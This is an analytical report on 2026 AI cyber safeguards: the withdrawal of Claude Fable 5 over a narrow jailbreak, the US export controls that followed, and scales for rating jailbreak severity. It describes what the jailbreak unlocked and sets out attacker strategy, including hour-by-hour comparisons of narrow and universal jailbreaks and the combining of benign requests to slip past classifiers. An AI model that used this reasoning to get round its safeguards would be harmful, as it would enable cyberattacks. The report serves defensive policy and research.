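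Outsiders benefit unequally from such sharing. A small company that uses Linux gets the Linux patches, but if it wrote its own booking system, nobody in the programme will probably search that for flaws, while an attacker with a comparable model can. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 had them at the time.

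On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened access further by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals models with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing move to the highest.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
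| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. This is far more open than a list of partners picked by Anthropic. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier, however skilled they are. The US government takes part in reviewing every application for the highest tier, including applications from companies abroad.

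An attacker who takes over an account approved for trusted access does not need a jailbreak to get past the restrictions that Anthropic has lifted for that account. Anthropic therefore requires approved organisations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Those in the upper two tiers must also run background checks on their staff. With some exemptions, Anthropic keeps data on how members use the models so that it can look for misuse.

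## June 2026: Claude Fable 5 is withdrawn over a narrow jailbreak

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic said it now had the safeguards it had lacked for Mythos Preview. It released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, without the cyber safeguards, to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, after researchers at Amazon reported a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic then took both versions offline for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use.

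### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber classifiers to catch exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Users got a notice whenever a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions had no requests rerouted this way. In Anthropic's own tests, in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks.

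Anthropic set a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Neither the thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch nor an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. However, Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

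The 30-day data retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 covered all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' services. The company promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. Anthropic acknowledged that the change harmed its relations with customers.

A person known for jailbreaking AI models soon claimed to have broken the safeguards, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a summary of a SecurityWeek report. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak because the classifiers, which run separately from the model, still worked.

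### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models with the greatest cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days of access before they released a model to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

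The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5, so the company dealt with the government informally. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Agencies still had until the start of August to write the procedure, so it is unclear what step Anthropic had skipped.

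### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 in launch week, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models.

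POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a different origin for the warning. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June. They had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official told POLITICO. Dario Amodei then spoke to about half a dozen senior officials over three calls. He argued that the technique was specific and less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all safeguards. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Trump approved the controls, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity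 weaknesses*.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

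US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours, and most accounts come from unnamed people. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who previously ran the administration's AI policy, gave the government's version publicly the next day. Albergotti (2026) adds in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

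| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
| Chance to act voluntarily | Officials asked for hours, and the order was "a last resort" | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
| Amodei's response | He would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
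| Chinese access | It was part of the reason for the order | Officials did not raise it in these talks |

By either account, Anthropic had less than a day to respond. Its side says the first call came at 1 p.m., a little over four hours before the letter arrived.

### What the jailbreak unlocked

Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 on software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model identified some of the flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the night of the shutdown, called the flaws minor and previously known. It did not mention the exploit code, which the company described on 30 June.

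Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The results in Amazon's report therefore gave an attacker nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

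This comparison doesn't show how much the technique could have unlocked. If Haiku 4.5 can exploit a flaw, that flaw is too easy a test of Fable 5's full ability. A better test would be to use the jailbreak on difficult, unknown flaws and see whether Fable 5 found more of them than weaker models did. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and gave access only to routine defensive work, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

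Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the report showed the model helping with the ordinary work of finding, fixing and testing flaws. She thought that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 within months.

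Other security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, wrote to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They asked them to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future. The letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. According to Moussouris, her colleagues in the industry had not yet read Amazon's report. So although their letter is strong evidence that defenders wanted the model back, it is of little use in judging how far the jailbreak could go. It also contradicted Anthropic, which still maintained on 30 June that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If Anthropic was right, its safeguards and any weakness in them mattered more.

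### Why officials acted before the facts were settled

Officials could cite Anthropic's own warnings in support of their case. In April the company had judged a model of this class too dangerous to release to the public, and officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of its technology to those of a nuclear bomb. A senior official told POLITICO that the White House was baffled when Amodei would not take the model down to deal with a known weakness. Sacks, who usually opposes regulation, wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

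There is also a reasonable argument for acting on incomplete evidence. Anthropic could relaunch the model if the government had stopped it by mistake, but nobody could undo thefts or outages that attackers caused with it while officials waited for proof.

However, the order also harmed security, because it took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find flaws in important software. Hospitals and companies abroad lost Fable 5 without warning. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been using it. Politicians in France and Britain called for less dependence on American AI.

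Earlier worries about who had access to Mythos explain why the order covered Mythos 5 better than the jailbreak does, since that model's users had no cyber safeguards to get past. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The firm that other news reports identified denies any link to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

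### Whether any model could meet the standard

Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. That would be nearly true if the rule covered every model and every jailbreak, because AISI has jailbroken every model it tested.

Officials described a narrower rule, under which most releases could continue. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. This rule is hard to reconcile with AISI's measurements, which had put GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a more serious weakness than the one Amazon reported, yet the government let that model stay on sale. Mythos 5 may be somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, but no official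 published a measurement showing that it was more capable than GPT-5.5.

Another possible standard is how the developer responds to a reported jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's objection applies much less to this standard, because developers could meet it without preventing every jailbreak, but they would need enough time. Anthropic spent part of the next two and a half weeks training a new classifier. Nobody could have done that in 90 minutes, so the deadline left withdrawal as the only option.

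### Lawyers' doubts about the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives only a reply, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers.

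Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's powers were not designed for publicly available AI systems that people use over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. He thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Critics saw Lutnick's order as a form of licensing, which Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the executive order had ruled out ten days earlier. The executive order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Lutnick relied on separate export laws, so he may have complied with the executive order's wording while doing what developers had been led not to expect.

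Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks what facts support the supposed military intelligence risk and whether other models had the same abilities. It also asks whether the department had first asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had since told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

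### The claim of a political motive

The administration and Anthropic had been in conflict for months. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business before. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it is challenging the label in court. Sacks had accused the company of being "woke" and of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Dean Ball, an AI policy specialist who briefly served in the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", Nolan reports.

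Some of the officials' remarks add to the suspicion. One told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not prevent every jailbreak, the solution might be an "attitude fix". Only Anthropic received an order, even though Jassy had warned about every developer's models.

Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and considerable evidence supports them. The NSA had concerns before the jailbreak, and the warning about Fable 5 came from one of Anthropic's largest investors and several other companies. The administration had also let the launch go ahead, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. This looks more like mistrust of the company than a plan to punish it. Officials sincerely worried about Fable 5 might still have given more time to a company they trusted.

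### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials and government researchers at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The controls stayed in place after the talks because officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and access Mythos's abilities, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

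The government eventually accepted less. Tech Policy Press reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had its new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Moussouris's prediction was partly right, because blocking the technique also caused more false alarms on routine coding and made the model less useful for ordinary work.

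Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick ordered the restrictions. It does not show whether they thought the original jailbreak was harmless.

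Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the controls ended:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
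- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The early access goes beyond the executive order, under which the government would measure a model's cyber ability. Anthropic also agreed to submit its safeguards, the subject of the June dispute, for testing. Anthropic set no minimum period for these tests and did not promise to wait for the government's approval. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that the terms of the settlement still need careful scrutiny.

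Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne and began setting up a team to watch around the clock for important reports. On 12 June, neither side had a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic then started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

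## July 2026: how developers tell universal jailbreaks from narrow ones

In a 12 June statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic called Amazon's finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By 30 June the company was calling it minor. Developers and testers define terms like "narrow" and "universal" differently, so one may call a technique universal when another would not.

### Competing definitions

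Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they get past the classifiers. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer that the classifiers would normally block, but the answer falls inside the safety margin, or is at worst ambiguous, and is very unlikely to help an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific kind of harmful help. Anthropic usually considers its severity low to moderate, because the attacker can do little else with the technique. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. The company expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. It said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

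Soon after the launch, Anthropic had used "jailbreak" more strictly, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing biological weapons. A minor jailbreak would not count under that definition. The later usage is more practical because it gives developers and outside researchers a name for a finding that is real but may not matter much.

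Davies's team at AISI looks for jailbreaks that keep giving accurate help through all the exchanges a dangerous project requires. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

Testers define universal jailbreaks differently, so their counts are not comparable. Suppose a technique gets a model to answer seven of eight test questions. FAR.AI would call it universal because it succeeds 87.5% of the time. In the bounty for Anthropic's 2026 biological and chemical classifiers, it would have counted as high-risk but not universal, because a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight. AISI would want to know whether the answers stayed accurate as the user asked for more detail. A stricter definition also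 makes it easier for a developer to say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none in Fable 5 even under its looser definition, though it tried only a basic set of attacks.

### What Fable 5 blocks, and why some jailbreaks are harmless

In July Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not stop. It sorts requests into four groups.

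| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data to an attacker's devices | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
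| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because it helps attackers far more than defenders, although defenders regularly use some of the techniques. High-risk dual-use work is part of a security professional's ordinary job. It is legitimate if the system's owner has given permission, but a classifier can seldom confirm that from the text of a request.

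Anthropic wants to allow searches for software flaws that other widely available models could also find, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, or from the patch that fixes it, so Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Which flaws other models could find changes whenever another company releases a better model. The distinction is also hard to enforce, because a classifier can't determine from a request whether a rival model would succeed at it.

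Because of the safety margin, some jailbreaks do no harm. For example, Anthropic does not object to Fable 5 helping a user find simple flaws in a small program, but the classifiers may block the request and pass it to Opus 4.8, which can often do the job. A user who gets Fable 5 to answer anyway has jailbroken it, but has gained little that they could not have got from a weaker model without a jailbreak.

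A wider margin gives outsiders more of these harmless jailbreaks to find. A developer with no margin would have none, because its model would answer harmless requests without one. The number of jailbreaks found in a model is therefore a poor measure of its safety unless we also know how much harmless content its developer blocks. In biology, Anthropic blocks all the content it regards as dual use, plus a margin of content that is very likely benign. A biology user who gets only slightly past the classifiers should therefore reach nothing dangerous.

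### A project that needs twenty answers

A jailbreak's breadth matters most when a harmful project has many steps. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project needs 20 answers and the safeguards block all of them. An attacker can spend 10 hours finding a narrow jailbreak that yields one answer, or 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak that yields all 20. Every 10 hours of searching carries a 10% chance that the developer notices and shuts the attacker out for good. Getting all 20 answers through narrow jailbreaks would take 200 hours, and the attacker would have about a 12% chance of finishing before being shut out, compared with about 66% for the universal jailbreak.

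| Approach | Hours of searching | Chance of finishing before the developer notices |
|---|---|---|
| A new narrow jailbreak for each of the 20 answers | 200 | 0.9^20, or 12% |
| One universal jailbreak | 40 | 0.9^4, or 66% |
| A jailbreak that yields 16 answers, plus four narrow ones | 80 | 0.9^8, or 43% |
| Two narrow jailbreaks, for an expert who already knows the other 18 answers | 20 | 0.9^2, or 81% |

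With narrow jailbreaks, the attacker does five times as much work and will probably lose access before finishing. The jailbreak in the third row just passes FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters. It would not count as universal in Anthropic's bounty, but it saves the attacker most of the work, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

A universal jailbreak is also more dangerous if it spreads, because people who receive it don't have to find their own and need little skill to use it. People could also share a list of 20 narrow jailbreaks, but the developer could block anyone still working on the project by fixing one they still needed. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker may get through all 20 questions in an afternoon, before the developer fixes it.

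The advantage of a universal jailbreak depends on how long it takes to find. If it took more than 200 hours, it would no longer save the first attacker any time.

In the last row, the expert has no reason to use a universal jailbreak, because two narrow ones take half the time and carry less risk of discovery. A jailbreak's breadth is therefore a good measure of the danger from novices, who need help at nearly every step, but not of the danger from trained people who need help with only a few. Anthropic's tests suggested that skilled users gain the most from its strongest models.

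### When one answer is enough

The argument from many steps is also weaker in cyber. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program and writes a working exploit for it, an attacker can use that one answer against every organisation that runs the program. Even a very narrow jailbreak, one that works only for that flaw, could therefore enable many attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues more generally that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when aimed at high-risk domains.

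Answers are also harder to count when the model acts on its own. A single instruction can start a long attack, such as the 32-step break-in on AISI's simulated company network. An attacker who gets past the safeguards once may not need any further answers.

An attacker can also get serious help without a jailbreak by combining the answers to requests that defenders routinely make, such as for a list of a company's public systems, an explanation of a known flaw or a summary of what a patch changed. The safety margin stops some of these requests, which is one argument for keeping it wide. For requests it doesn't stop, the developer has to notice the pattern through account monitoring. A system for grading jailbreaks does not cover this misuse, since no safeguard has failed.

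### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers need a scale for rating jailbreaks because they do not expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof shows that some jailbreak exists, but not how long it would take to find or how much harm it would do. A broad enough rule can still block endless ways of wording a request, as Anthropic's did when it diverted almost all biology questions, but it also denies answers to legitimate users.

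Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). The company intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores for four properties, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
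|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Help that existing tools or weaker models also give | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused (a score of 4) |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on | A technique that works on a single flaw (zero) | A technique that works on many different targets or kinds of attack |
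| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps the technique secret (zero) | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full marks) |

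Capability gain is about expertise in cyber attacks, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. If a jailbroken model produces many results and only a few work, it scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick out the ones that work.

A drawback of Anthropic's emphasis on experts is that a jailbreak may get a low score for capability gain if it lets many unskilled people carry out ordinary attacks but does not help experts. Yet OpenAI's High threshold for cyber partly covers such an increase in the number of attacks. Anthropic could answer that unskilled attackers already have ready-made tools for ordinary attacks, but this holds only if the jailbroken model is no easier for them to use than those tools.

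The developer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", and adding the scores makes sense on that reading. If each point stands for a multiple, adding points multiplies the underlying quantities, so a jailbreak that is twice as useful and twice as easy to find would be about four times as dangerous.

A score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0. If the attacker gains nothing, the product is zero, however easy or well known the technique is. With a plain sum, the other three scores could still add up to a high total. A zero for breadth does not end the scoring, because an attacker can do a lot of damage with a single flaw.

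Adding up the scores can still rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, a technique that gives expert help with one flaw but is hard to find and use might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A technique that gives slight help with many tasks and is easier to find and use might score 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. If the flaw is in software that millions of companies use, the first technique is more dangerous despite its lower total.

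Anthropic allows for such cases by letting the developer raise the provisional level. It gives three examples of when this might be appropriate: a single output is severe enough to warrant a response on its own, the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one. The developer may not lower the level. Anthropic does not explain this rule, but the rule prevents a company that wants to keep its model on sale from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. It does not protect against scores that are too low in the first place.

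### Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Anthropic illustrates the scale with three versions of the Log4Shell example. In two, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak gives the attacker a capability gain. In the third, the model finds the flaw today, and the scoring ends at CJS-0 because the capability gain is zero. The model does the same thing in all three versions, but in the third the attacker has better alternatives to using it.

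If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, even in 2021. The developer could still have used its discretion to raise the level, because Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of when a developer might do so.

The present-day example also shows a limit of the method. If a researcher tries a jailbreak only on Log4Shell, the result is CJS-0 whether the model works out the flaw from the code alone or remembers it from training, as a current model may. A model that can work it out might also find flaws that nobody knows about. To show this larger gain, the researcher would have to look for unknown flaws, and finding them would give the researcher the dangerous information the safeguards are meant to withhold.

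The same difficulty applies to scoring what Amazon's researchers found. On the facts Anthropic published, the finding is CJS-0, because weaker models could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration exploit, so the capability gain is zero. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agrees that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but acknowledges knowing very little about the specifics.

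Capability gain is also the most disputed score, because officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether users could access Mythos's abilities. Neither has published a test of the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find.

If the capability gain were even one point, the other three scores would also count. Breadth would be above zero, because the technique worked on several flaws. Ease of weaponization would probably be high, since Techzine's account suggests that the technique took little skill. Discoverability is harder to score because two of Anthropic's rules conflict. Amazon's researchers found the technique within days of the launch, which suggests the maximum score. But Amazon reported it to Anthropic and the government without publishing it, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero.

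A one-point disagreement over capability gain could therefore move the finding from the bottom of the scale to a much higher score. With this scale, the two sides in June would have had a more precise question to argue about and a test that might have answered it, but they would not have agreed on a score in the few hours they had.

The finding is also hard to place among Anthropic's four groups. Anthropic describes everything the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. Searching for simple flaws fits that description, but Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use. Anthropic can reasonably reply that a demonstration for a minor, known flaw is far from being a weapon, but someone relying on the July list could just as reasonably call the finding a narrow harmful jailbreak.

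### Who does the scoring, and against what baseline

Anthropic chose the models for its comparison with Fable 5 and ran the tests itself. Developers who use the scale will often run their own tests too, because they know most about their own safeguards and hear about many jailbreaks first. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will have the same credibility problem as software makers' ratings of their own flaws. It would prefer that an independent body take over the work, such as OWASP, which publishes security guidance and is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest in who runs the scale. But his criticism is sound, because the developer's estimate of capability gain can determine the result by itself. A government tester such as CAISI or AISI could make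 that estimate instead.

Resilient Cyber also draws lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's scale. It cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. CVSS scores leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

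Anthropic's draft accounts for some of what CVSS misses, since two of its four axes concern how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem, but none of the four measures whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Active use appears only in Anthropic's description of the most severe class, which might include a jailbreak that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

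Resilient Cyber also objects that the same jailbreak matters far more in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A company that installs a model should consider this difference. The difference matters less to a developer deciding whether to release a model to the public, because attackers can choose the setting that suits them and the developer has to plan for the most dangerous one.

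Anthropic accepted from the start that any method of scoring jailbreaks would be imperfect, and it asked for criticism. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the argument about who should own the scale.

A different problem is that the baseline moves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that an advanced ability may later become commonplace defensive practice. Attackers benefit from the same progress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports a later test in which Anthropic had models attack Google's Chrome browser in an isolated environment. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with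 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance.

In June, a jailbreak that made Fable 5 as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits would have provided a large capability gain. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, the same jailbreak might have provided almost none, even if Anthropic had not fixed it. This correctly reflects the extra danger, since an attacker would gain little by jailbreaking Fable 5. But it also means one developer's weak safeguards reduce the official severity of every other developer's failures. If jailbroken models count as existing tools, two developers with equally poor safeguards could each cite the other's model as the reason its own jailbreak does not matter.

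### The industry's version

OpenAI was not among the partners that Anthropic named when it began drafting its scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which includes OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's July document "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework, but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write it.

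The Forum also uses a moving baseline and four scores, each from zero to three: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets three for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign. This is a much lower bar than FAR.AI's, which requires a jailbreak to work on three quarters of all harmful requests. A jailbreak gets zero for ease of deployment if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model, and three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.

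Some of the differences address weaknesses in Anthropic's draft. The Forum gives the top score for capability gain when a jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. Testers can measure this by running the same harmless exercises on both versions, without finding a dangerous new flaw. Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the other scores, so a jailbreak of little use should not get a high rating just because it is easy and famous. A zero for ease of discovery means an attacker needs a lot of computing power, privileged access or special infrastructure. As Tom's Hardware describes it, this score does not depend on whether the finder kept the jailbreak secret, which removes the conflict that complicates the Amazon case.

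The Forum says that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is not necessarily harmless, and that developers should still deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security practice.

The framework is not yet in regular use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it until then. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the framework as Forum members, but neither they nor Amazon appear to have announced that they base release decisions on either scale. No government appears to have adopted either one. The Forum's version would make it less likely that every company invents its own scale, which Resilient Cyber called the worst outcome, but the companies whose models it rates would still own it.

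An agreed rating would not settle when to withdraw a model either. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. It has not named a severity level at which it would take a model offline, and the government has not named one at which it would order a withdrawal.

### No equivalent for biology

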